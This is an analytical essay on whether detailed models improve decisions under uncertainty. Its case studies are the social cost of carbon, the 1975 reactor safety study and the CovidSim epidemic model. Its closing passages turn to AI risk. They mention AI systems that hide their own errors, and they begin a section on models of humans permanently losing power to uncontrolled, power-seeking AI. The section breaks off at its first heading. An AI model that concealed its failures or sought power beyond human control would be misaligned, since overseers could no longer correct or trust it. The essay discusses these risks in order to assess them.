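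Metcalf and Stock argue that an agency that must compare costs with benefits needs a figure for climate harm, because leaving it out amounts to treating the harm as zero. They compare five alternatives to the government's method, including Pindyck's panel of experts, and find all of them worse. Outsiders would find it hard to replicate a panel's estimate, and the panel would be open to political pressure, since governments tend to balance such panels by opinion. They add that research on ordinary climate damage is improving, and that this damage matters most to poor countries.

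Pindyck's 2015 paper allows experts on the panel to base their opinions on IAMs if they wish. This answers one of Metcalf and Stock's objections to the panel, that experts barred from using IAMs would be ignoring the best available science. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Pindyck wants judgements stated openly and Metcalf and Stock want a procedure that others can repeat. Publishing a table of each expert's probabilities and reasons would partly meet both aims.

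Other economists think the models need more detail. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* argues that handling uncertainty properly may require richer, more realistic models than the standard ones, and that including it can significantly change the best policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reviews methods for this, including robust decision making, which looks for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures. Unlike Pindyck's ratio, richer models can show how a government should act now if it expects to learn more later, but they still need a damage function.

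### The official American number

The US government has tried most of the possible answers to this dispute. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel economy standards assigned no value to cutting greenhouse gases because it considered the value too uncertain. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies then produced their own figures, which Metcalf and Stock collect. In 2008 the fuel economy agency proposed $7 a tonne and later recommended $33 for worldwide harm or $2 for harm to the United States alone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used $40 or $68 for worldwide harm, depending on the discount rate, and $1 or $4 for domestic harm.

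In 2009 the Obama administration set up an Interagency Working Group to produce one official figure for the social cost of carbon. The group combined three IAMs (DICE, PAGE and FUND) with five scenarios for growth and emissions, and ran each combination 10,000 times with different values for climate sensitivity, for a total of 150,000 runs at each of three discount rates. The group then averaged the results, giving every model and scenario equal weight. Its 2010 estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $26 at the central discount rate of 3%. By 2016 newer versions of the models had raised this to $42, with estimates of $12 at a rate of 5% and $62 at 2.5%.

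Despite running 150,000 simulations, the group did not claim to have found the right discount rate. Pindyck says its members chose 3% because it was acceptable to all of them. FUND consistently gave lower damage than the other two models, and the group averaged its results with theirs without saying why they differed or which model was more credible.

Politics strongly influenced the later changes. The first Trump administration disbanded the group and counted only domestic harm (Heritage Foundation, 2025). In EPA's 2008 figures, counting only domestic harm had lowered the estimate from $40 to $1 at a 3% discount rate. The Biden administration returned to an official estimate and introduced three new models, and the figure reached $190 a tonne (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

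In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group again by executive order. That May Clark (2025), his acting head of regulation, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer kept a uniform estimate. They were to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly required. Even where court rulings made them count tonnes of emissions, they were not to put a money value on the harm, because the uncertainties were "too great". His list of uncertainties includes the discount rate, future growth and the link between warming and economic loss, all of which Pindyck had raised. It also includes whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, though Pindyck does not dispute that they are.

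EPA soon applied the policy. In June 2025 it proposed to repeal limits on carbon from power plants, and its analysis gave no monetary value to the climate damage, according to *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025). On 12 February 2026 it rescinded the finding that underlay its greenhouse gas rules for vehicles and abolished the vehicle standards too, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026). EPA argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority for such rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains. An estimate of harm per tonne has little bearing on a decision made on those grounds. Clark's memo was still the general policy in 2026.

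EPA still relied on uncertain forecasts after dropping the climate estimate. The Daily Herald reports that the agency calculated the effects of the vehicle repeal under eight scenarios, with different fuel prices, discount rates and assumptions about how much buyers value fuel savings. Officials repeatedly cited a single figure, $1.3 trillion in savings. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) found that the same analysis put the costs between hundreds of billions of dollars and more than $1.4 trillion, so at the high end they would exceed the savings.

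Opponents of climate policy have quoted Pindyck, a leading critic of the models, with approval. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, used his remark that modellers can get "almost any result one desires". But Pindyck compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, and he does not think ignorance is a reason to wait. In 2013 he pointed to a case for taking the government's model-based figure, then $21 or $33, as a rough and politically acceptable starting point for a carbon tax.

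### Did the number change any decisions?

Metcalf and Stock wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, the social cost of carbon had never been the deciding factor in a major regulation. One would expect this if most rules were far from the switching point. On the 2016 figures, a rule that cuts emissions in 2020 for $10 a tonne passes at all three discount rates. One that costs $80 a tonne fails at all three and passes only if officials use the separate high-damage estimate of $123. For such rules, a rough figure is already a requisite model, and a better damage function would not change the decision.

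A rule that costs $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided fails a cost-benefit test at a 3% discount rate but passes at 2.5%. An official deciding on the rule would do better to argue openly about the discount rate than to order more model runs.

The lack of any figure has mattered in court. In 2014 a federal judge in Colorado overturned the government's approval of a coal mine expansion because the agency had counted the benefits of the coal but not the harm from its emissions. The judge noted that a method for valuing the harm was available. Any defensible estimate above zero would have met that objection, including one from Pindyck's short calculation.

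### Complexity or ungrounded numbers

Pindyck's main objections apply to DICE as much as to larger IAMs, so this history is not a clear warning against complicated models. DICE is small. Nordhaus counts 12 behavioural equations and about 240 lines of code in the 2017 version, while the largest IAMs have as many as half a million variables. Pindyck's objection about discounting also applies to his own alternative.

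Oceans and land absorb a smaller share of CO2 as emissions grow, but earlier versions of DICE were too simple to reflect this and assumed a constant share. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of detailed carbon models in which 30% of a small pulse of carbon was still in the air after 100 years, against 70% of a pulse fifty times larger. They replaced the old equations with a set that allows for this, though the new ones still do poorly for very large pulses. The change made DICE more complicated and probably better, because modelers could base the extra equations on physical research.

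Extra detail in the damage function has had less evidence to support it. PAGE calculates losses region by region, and FUND also divides them by sector, such as farming and forestry. Pindyck considers their equations as arbitrary as the single one in DICE, and quotes FUND's developer, Richard Tol, calling one of these equations "ad hoc". Splitting a guess into a dozen regional guesses adds no evidence and makes the guesswork harder to notice.

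Some detailed work on climate damage is based on data. Nordhaus reports that hurricane damage in the United States rises with roughly the ninth power of wind speed, so winds 10% stronger do more than twice the damage. A curve of world output against temperature doesn't show this relationship. But hurricanes account for a small part of total climate damage, and researchers would need many such studies, plus a way to add up their results, before they could replace the curve.

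Old forecasts also suggest that the weakness lies in the economic projections. The 1992 version of DICE projected 1.17°C of warming by 2015, almost exactly what the latest version gives for that year. Its projections of world output were, in Barrage and Nordhaus's words, "a complete disaster". It put output in 2100 at $109 trillion, against $774 trillion in the 2023 version, although part of the gap comes from a change in the method of comparing currencies. A more detailed climate component would not have improved the output projections.

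More detailed models have not moved estimates of the social cost of carbon far from DICE's either. Barrage and Nordhaus found that EPA's 2022 draft estimates, from newer and more elaborate models, closely match those of DICE-2023 at the same discount rates, which ran from 1.5% to 2.5%. At 2%, DICE gives $170 for 2020, not far from the Biden administration's $190. This is only weak evidence that either figure is right, because the models draw on overlapping research about damage. But it suggests that an official who had DICE and a chosen discount rate would have gained little from the larger models.

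The main fault is that modellers and officials present ungrounded inputs as if they were measurements. The damage coefficient in DICE has four significant figures, although about a sixth of its value comes from a judgmental adjustment. Barrage and Nordhaus disclose this, and DICE is small enough that a reader can find the number and change it. Complexity makes the fault worse by hiding such choices. Pindyck gives the example of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study that predicted economic collapse as resources ran out. He says its models amounted to a short and doubtful argument with growth rates attached, and that people trusted them because they ran on a computer.

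The National Research Council's grid avoids this kind of false precision, and the council said that only order-of-magnitude estimates seemed warranted. Metcalf and Stock found its study unsatisfactory because regulators could not use a range of $1 to $100 in their calculations. Their objection is reasonable, because the agencies' separate figures in 2008 had produced inconsistent rules of thumb for the same tonne of emissions. A government can reasonably adopt one figure as a convention, much as the working group adopted a 3% discount rate, provided it also publishes the grid and the switching point for each rule. The group did publish four figures for each year, including the high-damage one, but senators drafting a carbon fee in 2014 took the central estimate and proposed to start at $42 a tonne.

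## The 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents

Nuclear power is a better place than climate economics to look for the benefits of a detailed model, because engineers can test a pump thousands of times, while nobody can test how an economy copes with 5°C of warming. The most famous example is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its document number. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led the study, which involved 60 people, took three years and cost about $4 million.

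### Why regulators wanted probabilities

Early regulators listed the failures they considered credible, such as the rupture of a main cooling pipe, and required designs that could cope with each one, without calculating the chance of an accident. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the regulator, describes the problems with this approach. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the worst accident that could happen. The projected consequences were alarming, and the AEC had no realistic estimate of how likely such an accident was.

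An update in 1965 produced even worse results because reactors had become larger, so the AEC hired a contractor to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. The estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lowest estimate, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe between catastrophes. The AEC did not believe the figures and never published the update.

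It attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in a thousand. An analyst who treats them as independent will put the chance of both failing at one in a million. If the same mechanic serviced both pumps badly, the true chance could be close to one in a thousand.

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator critical of nuclear power, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer met Rasmussen in March 1972, and Nuclear News (2021) reports that Rasmussen proposed calculating the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and adding them up. Rasmussen warned that the data might be too poor for accurate results, and Hanauer thought they might have to learn by trying.

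### From a power cut to a melted core

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and shows what could happen next, branching at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. It closely resembles the decision tree that Phillips drew for the manufacturer's board. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system, and the analyst traces the possible causes back until they reach parts with known failure rates.

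In one of the team's examples, a plant's safety equipment needs both alternating and direct current. If each supply fails one time in a thousand, the equipment loses power about two times in a thousand, because either failure is enough. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators are both down, so the analyst multiplies the chance of losing the grid by the chance that the generators then fail.

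The event tree combines such results into accident sequences. One sequence in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study begins with a power cut. The reactor shuts down, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which will melt unless something cools it.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.2 per year |
| The backup water supply also fails | 0.00015 |
| Grid power does not return within about an hour | 0.2 |

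The product is 0.000006, or about one core melt in 170,000 years of running one reactor. Roughly half the time, power would come back soon enough to run the equipment that protects the containment building around the reactor. If power did not return in time, there was about a 60% chance that pressure would burst the building. That gives a large release of radioactivity about twice in a million years.

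The study used fault trees to find dependencies like the one behind the middle number. The reactor shared one of its emergency diesel generators with the reactor next door, and in a power cut the generator could serve only one of them. The backup water supply was therefore more likely to fail in a power cut (0.00015) than at other times (0.00004). An analyst who used the ordinary figure would have underestimated the probability of the sequence by a factor of almost four.

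### What the detail revealed

Regulators had put most of their effort into the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The team's figures for a pressurised water reactor, one of the two types it studied, pointed elsewhere:

| Size of hole | Breaks per million reactor-years | Resulting core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

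Small breaks were ten times as common as large ones, and the pumps meant to deal with them were not much more reliable than the pumps for large ones. In the other type, the boiling water reactor, the main danger came from ordinary events such as shutdowns. A plant shuts down about ten times a year, and its cooling systems have to work each time.

The study's most useful finding may have concerned a pair of valves that separated the reactor's high-pressure water from an emergency cooling system built for about a quarter of that pressure. If both valves failed, the water would burst the emergency system and escape outside the containment building. One valve could fail without anyone noticing, which left the plant relying on the other. The team put the chance of this accident at 4 in a million per year, which made it the leading cause of the larger releases from that reactor. The team also calculated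 that testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely, an option that no one could have identified from a single estimate of the chance of a meltdown.

Even so, the team decided that all its fault trees had gone into "more detail than was needed". It had identified about a thousand sequences that ended in a core melt. It first ran many of them with crude, pessimistic assumptions, then reworked only those that still seemed important. The team could also tolerate poor data. Most of the failure rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, but a sequence that contributes a thousandth of the risk remains unimportant even if the estimate is ten times too low. This is similar to Phillips's approach, except that the engineers had to build a large model before they could tell which parts they needed.

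### The summary and its critics

The results caused trouble when officials used them to reassure the public. The study's executive summary gave a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, told Congress that a major accident was as unlikely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. Unlike poker odds, which anyone can calculate from the cards in a deck, the reactor estimate depended on hundreds of uncertain judgements.

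The AEC's regulatory successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Hal Lewis after complaints from Congress. In their 1978 report, which Bartel summarises, they praised the fault trees and strongly endorsed the method for use in regulation. They also found that the study team had understated its uncertainties, assumed unrealistically successful evacuations, and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The team had studied only two reactors, both running at full power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute risk figures, though it still considered the study's insights important.

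The criticism about fires was well founded, because the team had judged them unimportant without modelling them. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Such a fire is a common-cause failure, the kind that had ruined the 1965 estimates. The team then estimated that fires might add about 20% to the chance of a core melt. It concluded that this was within its existing margin of error, but it had based the estimate on only one fire.

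### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's retreat, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump failure raised the pressure, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve while the operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps they needed.

This accident was a small loss of coolant, which Rasmussen's team had ranked as a greater danger than large pipe breaks. The containment building held most of the radioactivity, as the team had expected it would in many core melts. But the team had studied a different reactor design, and its trees included no sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because they misread an instrument. The accident therefore supports the team's ranking of dangers more than its account of how people behave.

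The Three Mile Island accident is weaker evidence about the study's probabilities. The team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975 and perhaps 400 by the time of the accident. The team's figure implies about a 2% chance of a core melt in those 400 reactor-years. The accident is therefore some evidence that the figure was too low, though one accident cannot settle the matter. But Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies had turned out "more or less right", and a larger NRC study in 1990 found plants somewhat safer than Rasmussen had.

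After the accident, the NRC and the industry extended the method to fires, earthquakes and human error. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using it alongside the older fixed design rules in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and methods allowed. Regulators also set numerical benchmarks, including a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

Checking a plant against a benchmark takes a more precise model than searching for weak points does. The 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 was only a factor of 2 below the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The team gave its accident probabilities a margin of a factor of 5 either way, which would put the true figure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. The estimate therefore could not show whether a plant met the benchmark, and the reviewers thought even these margins were too narrow. The case for testing the valves hardly depends on such margins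 if the test is cheap. Even good evidence did not guarantee quick action. The study had identified a total loss of power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

### What a full diagram can hide

Rasmussen's team acknowledged that nobody can prove a complicated fault tree includes every important path to failure. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault trees* (1978) tested whether an experienced reader would notice a large gap, using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

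People who saw the whole tree put 8% of cases under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have put about 47% under "all other problems". Instead, they put 14% there and divided the rest among the branches they could see.

The shortened diagram looks complete because the percentages still add up to 100 and there is a box for everything else. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject did better than novices but still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

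The remedy depends on why people make the error. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: people cannot easily think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust whoever drew the tree. Asking people to list causes before they see the diagram would help with the first problem, but clearer labels would be better for the second.

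Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree made little difference. If a model breaks one danger into twenty steps and leaves another in a single box, readers may worry more about the first just because it takes up more of the page. Rasmussen's team worked from failure rates instead of impressions, so the experiment does not show that its calculations were wrong. But the team still had to decide which branches to draw, and it initially left out fire.

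### What carries over to AI

Rasmussen's team had a physical reason to think its list was nearly complete. A large release of radioactivity can happen only if the fuel melts, and engineers know what makes fuel melt. Jackson and colleagues argue that advanced AI has no comparable boundary, since general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their own errors. Touzet and colleagues add that developers train these systems on data instead of assembling them from parts they designed. There is therefore no blueprint to check for the equivalent of a shared generator or a weak pair of valves.

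The data for AI are also worse. The reactor team could take most failure rates from the records of coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, which have similar pumps and valves. The team warned against applying its results to more than 100 reactors or more than about five years ahead, because designs would change. Estimates of AI risk could become outdated sooner, because developers often replace their leading systems within months.

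The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study team left sabotage out of its calculations because it could find no convincing way to estimate how often people would attempt it. This omission matters more for AI than it did for reactors, because a model of criminals using AI is entirely about deliberate attacks. Criminals also adapt to safeguards in a way that pumps do not, and may try another route when one is blocked.

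These differences weaken the case for trusting a total risk figure for AI. They do less to weaken the argument that writing assumptions down is worthwhile even when the numbers are poor. SaferAI, a group that builds such models, cites the reactor study as a precedent for this reason. Lewis's reviewers could criticize the evacuation estimates because the study team had published them. Before 1975, judgements about which accidents were "credible" had been much harder to challenge because nobody had attached numbers to them.

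Reviewers find it easier to criticise an assumption on the page than to notice a missing one. AI modellers could reduce this problem by asking outside experts to list the ways a system might cause harm before showing them the diagram. If the experts keep naming routes to harm that the model lacks, the modellers should add them before splitting the existing routes into finer steps. Firm requirements can also help with failures that nobody has listed. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power, combine risk estimates with firm requirements for the worst events. They doubt that AI developers can yet guarantee that their systems meet such requirements, because nobody understands the systems well enough.

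## An epidemic simulation with hundreds of parameters

Rasmussen's team had three years to build its model of reactor accidents, but in March 2020 the British government had to choose a response to Covid-19 within days. Its advisers drew on an existing simulation, CovidSim, which epidemiologists at Imperial College London had built to plan for pandemic influenza and then adapted to the new virus. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used it in *Report 9* to compare two strategies.

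The strategies differ in their effect on R, the average number of people each case infects. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, so the virus spreads until enough people are immune. Suppression pushes R below 1, so case numbers fall, but it has to continue until a vaccine arrives. The team recommended suppression on 16 March, and Britain went into lockdown a week later.

### What the simulation added

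The simplest epidemic models sort people into those who can catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered. The number of new infections each day is β × S × I ÷ N, where N is the population and β reflects how often people meet and infect each other. Every policy enters this equation as a lower β. An official who wants to know what closing schools would achieve must first decide how much it would lower β, which is most of what the official wanted to find out.

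CovidSim divides the map into squares a kilometre wide and fills them with simulated people who match the census. Each person has a household, and many also have a school, university or workplace. About a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community. To represent home quarantine, the team doubled contacts within the household for 14 days, cut contacts in the community by 75%, and assumed that half of households would comply.

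Ferguson told Britain's Covid inquiry (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023) that simpler models mostly have to treat all such measures alike, as a change in contact rates or in R. He added that CovidSim without its households, schools and workplaces should give much the same results as a simple model.

### Mitigation, suppression and a short calculation

The team estimated that if nobody changed their behaviour, 81% of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and 510,000 would die. A textbook formula gives almost the same death toll. The share of people infected by the end of an epidemic, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). With the team's R of 2.4, z is 0.88. Multiplying this by 65 million people and the team's fatality rate of 0.9% gives roughly 515,000 deaths. The match is partly luck, because with an R of 2 the formula gives about 466,000 deaths and the simulation gives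 410,000.

The choice of strategy depended more on hospital beds. In the simulation, the best mitigation package isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s away from others. It halved deaths but still required at least eight times as many intensive care beds as were available.

We can check this roughly without a simulation. With an R of 2.4, the epidemic stops growing once 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of people are immune, which means about 38 million infections. By the team's figures, 4.4% of infected people need hospital care, and 30% of those need about ten days in intensive care. That is 500,000 intensive care patients and 5 million bed-days. Britain had about 5,000 intensive care beds, so treating everyone would take 1,000 days even if patients arrived at a steady rate. If the true demand were half that estimate, it would still take 500 days. Protecting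 older people would help, because they need the most care, but cases in a real epidemic peak, which makes the shortage worse.

So if the aim was to keep hospitals working, a few lines of arithmetic favoured the same strategy. New inputs also seem to have mattered more than the model's structure. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and Britain doubled the expected demand for intensive care. According to Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020), Steven Riley had already urged the government to abandon mitigation in a paper dated 9 March. Riley was also at Imperial and co-wrote Report 9, so his advice was not fully independent.

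Neither the simulation nor the arithmetic could show whether suppression would do more good than harm. The team expected suppression to have profound social and economic effects but left them out of the analysis. CovidSim did not model the economy, despite having more than 900 parameters.

### Which parameters mattered

In 2021 a team of Dutch, British and Polish researchers measured how uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs affected its predictions. Edeling and Crommelin, two of the researchers, explain that the computation needed for such a study rises exponentially with the number of inputs varied. CovidSim had 940 inputs, though many, such as the vaccination settings, played no part in these runs. With advice from Imperial, the team chose 60 that might matter, then used trial runs to narrow these to 19. They then ran the model on a supercomputer 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, varying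 the 19 inputs between runs.

In both scenarios the government isolates cases and quarantines households throughout. It adds social distancing and school closures when weekly intensive care cases pass a trigger, and lifts them when cases fall. In the table, relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and variance is the square of the standard deviation.

| | Low trigger | High trigger |
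|---|---|---|
| R without any measures | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that trigger closures | 60 | 400 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Relative spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Variance due to the three leading inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs acting separately | just under 80% | about 90% |

The three most influential inputs were how much social distancing reduces contacts, how soon people with symptoms isolate, and the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The first two describe how people respond to policy. Inputs describing geography and places had little effect, although they account for much of CovidSim's complexity.

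With the low trigger, the relative spread of predicted deaths was about three times that of the average input. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the output combines 19 errors and is being compared with an input that has only one. Multiplying just eight or nine independent inputs, each with a spread of 19.5%, would produce about the same spread.

More seriously, the actual British death toll did not fit well within the predicted range in either scenario. Simulated infections took off too late, which suggests that the epidemic began earlier than Imperial had assumed. The researchers varied the 19 inputs but kept the equations and each scenario's policy fixed, so their range left out other kinds of uncertainty. But Report 9 compared policies and did not claim to forecast the death toll.

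Exponential growth makes any epidemic model sensitive to its inputs, even an equation with a single parameter. In a further statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated that the epidemic had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, within the range that Report 9 explored. Over 30 days, the faster rate multiplies infections by about 276 and the slower one by about 141.

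Puy and Saltelli have a different worry about large models, which is mistakes in the code. CovidSim had about 15,000 lines, written over some 13 years. Commercial software averages 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines, and at that rate CovidSim would have 15 to 375. Ferguson points out that outside groups reproduced Report 9's results, but rerunning the same code reproduces its errors too. His team also switches off the households, schools and workplaces and compares the output with a simple model's. This is a better check, though it cannot test the parts that are switched off.

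### Effective dimension

Most of CovidSim's 940 inputs hardly affect its results, so the number of inputs is a poor measure of the model's complexity. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) propose a measure called effective dimension, which counts only what influences the output. It consists of two numbers. One is the number of parameters that each account for more than 5% of the output's variance, including their interactions with other parameters. The other is the size of the largest groups of interacting parameters that an analyst must consider to explain 99% of the variance.

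Suppose three parameters acting separately explain 50%, 25% and 10% of the variance, and interactions between pairs explain the remaining 15%. All three parameters pass the 5% mark, so the first number is 3. The second number is 2, because separate effects explain only 85% of the variance and pairs explain the rest. Puy and colleagues did not calculate either number for CovidSim. The study of its 19 inputs implies that the second was at least 2 in both scenarios, since separate effects explained no more than about 90% of the variance.

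They first tested the idea on artificial functions, including more than two million that a computer assembled at random from 13 basic shapes. The spread of the output tended to grow with the number of parameters and the size of the interacting groups. They then tested models from three fields. One follows radioactive material from a waste store through a buffer and the ground to people's drinking water. Over the model's four stages, the number of influential parameters rose from 1 to 2, then to 5 and then to 6. The spread also rose at each stage, most sharply when the material entered the ground.

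Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people receive. This would make compliance easier to check. But someone still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and that depends on the dose.

They tested structural uncertainty with a model of irrigation water use. Two common equations for how much water crops lose to the air can give estimates that differ by a factor of 2 or more. Choosing between the equations at random added only one influential parameter but greatly widened the range of results.

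The third test used three Covid models of increasing detail. Adding vaccination to the basic model left the spread of its predictions almost unchanged. Adding different vaccination strategies, with separate groups for one and two doses, made predictions of the epidemic's later course much less certain. Puy and colleagues therefore prefer the middle model for studying the effects of vaccination. But that model could not help a government decide whether to delay second doses, because it does not distinguish one dose from two.

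The link between detail and uncertainty is a tendency, as the paper's title indicates, and some models with different effective dimensions had the same spread. Whether adding inputs widens the range of a model's output depends on how the model combines them, so a simpler argument that people often give for the link is too strong. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) infers that uncertainty grows with the number of inputs because 100 inputs that can each be low, central or high have more than 10^47 combinations, most of them far from the centre. But if the output is the average of 100 independent inputs, high and low values cancel, and adding inputs narrows its range.

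### The curve of omission and input error

If detail can both help and harm, there may be a best amount of it. *A short comment on statistical versus mathematical modelling* (Saltelli, 2019) plots two kinds of error against a model's complexity. As complexity increases, the error from leaving things out falls, while the error in the output caused by uncertain inputs rises. The sum of the two is lowest at an intermediate level of complexity.

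Suppose a model with n parts has an omission error of 16/n and an input error of n. The total error is 17 with one part, 8 with four and 17 with sixteen, so four parts is best. If the inputs are four times as uncertain, the input error becomes 4n and the best number of parts falls to two, which means that better data justify more detail.

Saltelli presents the curve as an idealised picture, and Puy and colleagues, who trace it to the ecologist O'Neill, call it the O'Neill conjecture. It does not hold for all models, because input error does not always rise, as the example of the average shows. The experiments by Puy and colleagues support the rising curve as a tendency, but they did not measure the falling one. That would require comparing the models with what happened, and their method is meant for cases where nobody has the data for that comparison.

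The curve also treats complexity as one quantity, although some details bring in far more error than others. British household sizes come from a census, while the share of households that would obey a quarantine was a guess. In *Five ways to make models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues describe a model of the nuclear waste site planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 sub-models, but the time water would take to reach the waste was uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. Neither refining the other parts nor simplifying the model would have reduced that uncertainty.

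### School closures and the case for detail

Defenders of detailed models can reply that a wide range may be more honest than a narrow one, but the width of the range has little to do with the size of the model. Saltelli and colleagues criticise the figure of 510,000 deaths for false precision, since Report 9's own results ran from 410,000 to 550,000 as R varied. Report 9 also put the fatality rate between 0.4% and 1.4%. Scaling the deaths in proportion gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000, and the textbook formula would be just as uncertain. A much earlier influenza model, *Influenza pandemic intervention planning using InfluSim*, produced widely varying epidemics when only four inputs were changed.

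*When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues instead for simple models. Three versions of a more detailed model differed more from one another than their average differed from a simple model, and the paper concludes that the extra detail does little for policy. This argument is good if the official only needs to know the course of the epidemic, but weaker if she must choose between measures that the simple model does not distinguish.

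A comparison between policies can also be clearer than the forecast for either one, because the same errors affect both forecasts. In Report 9, the best mitigation package cut deaths by 49% whether R was 2.2 or 2.4. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues, 2021) studied ways out of lockdown by varying the inputs to another simulation of individual people. Intermittent lockdown kept the epidemic within safe limits for only a small share of input values, and the other strategies did so for a larger share.

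Closing schools is the best example of a choice that needed CovidSim's structure. The table gives the peak number of intensive care beds needed in Report 9 when 100 new intensive care cases in a week trigger the measures. Britain had about 5,000 of these beds.

| R without any measures | Isolation, quarantine and distancing | The same plus school and university closures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3,500 | 1,300 |
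| 2.2 | 7,700 | 1,600 |
| 2.4 | 11,000 | 1,800 |
| 2.6 | 16,000 | 1,800 |

Staying within capacity required closing schools at an R of 2.2 but not at 2.0. The decision about schools therefore changed within the range of R the team considered plausible, unlike the choice between mitigation and suppression. Under three months of mitigation at an R of 2.4, the best package reduced deaths by 49%, but by only 29% when school closures were added. With schools closed, fewer people became immune while the measures lasted, so a larger wave followed. A simple equation can also produce a second wave, but its user would have to specify how much closing schools reduces contacts.

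In CovidSim that effect came partly from assumptions about influenza. The team set contacts in schools at twice the level elsewhere to match how often children caught influenza in past pandemics, and assumed that children pass on Covid-19 as much as adults do. Report 9 gives results for different values of R, but not of these assumptions. The later study of 19 inputs does not show how much the assumptions matter either. It measured total deaths under a policy that closed schools for long periods, so even a large error about schools might have had little effect on its results.

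CovidSim was too slow to fit repeatedly to new data, so in February 2020 Imperial's researchers also began building SirCovid, a simpler model that tracks groups of people by age and region. By the end of the year they were updating it weekly with hospital records, infection surveys and deaths. It represented every restriction as a change in contact rates, which was enough for estimating R and projecting hospital demand a few weeks ahead. Evidence on how readily children spread the virus would probably have helped the decision about schools more than further detail in either model.

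## Two models of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

Researchers could compare CovidSim's projections with the deaths that followed. They have no such record for the worst outcome people fear from AI, in which humans permanently lose power to systems they no longer control. Analysts have built a very short model of this danger and a very large one, and both rely on judgement for nearly every number.

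### Six premises multiplied together

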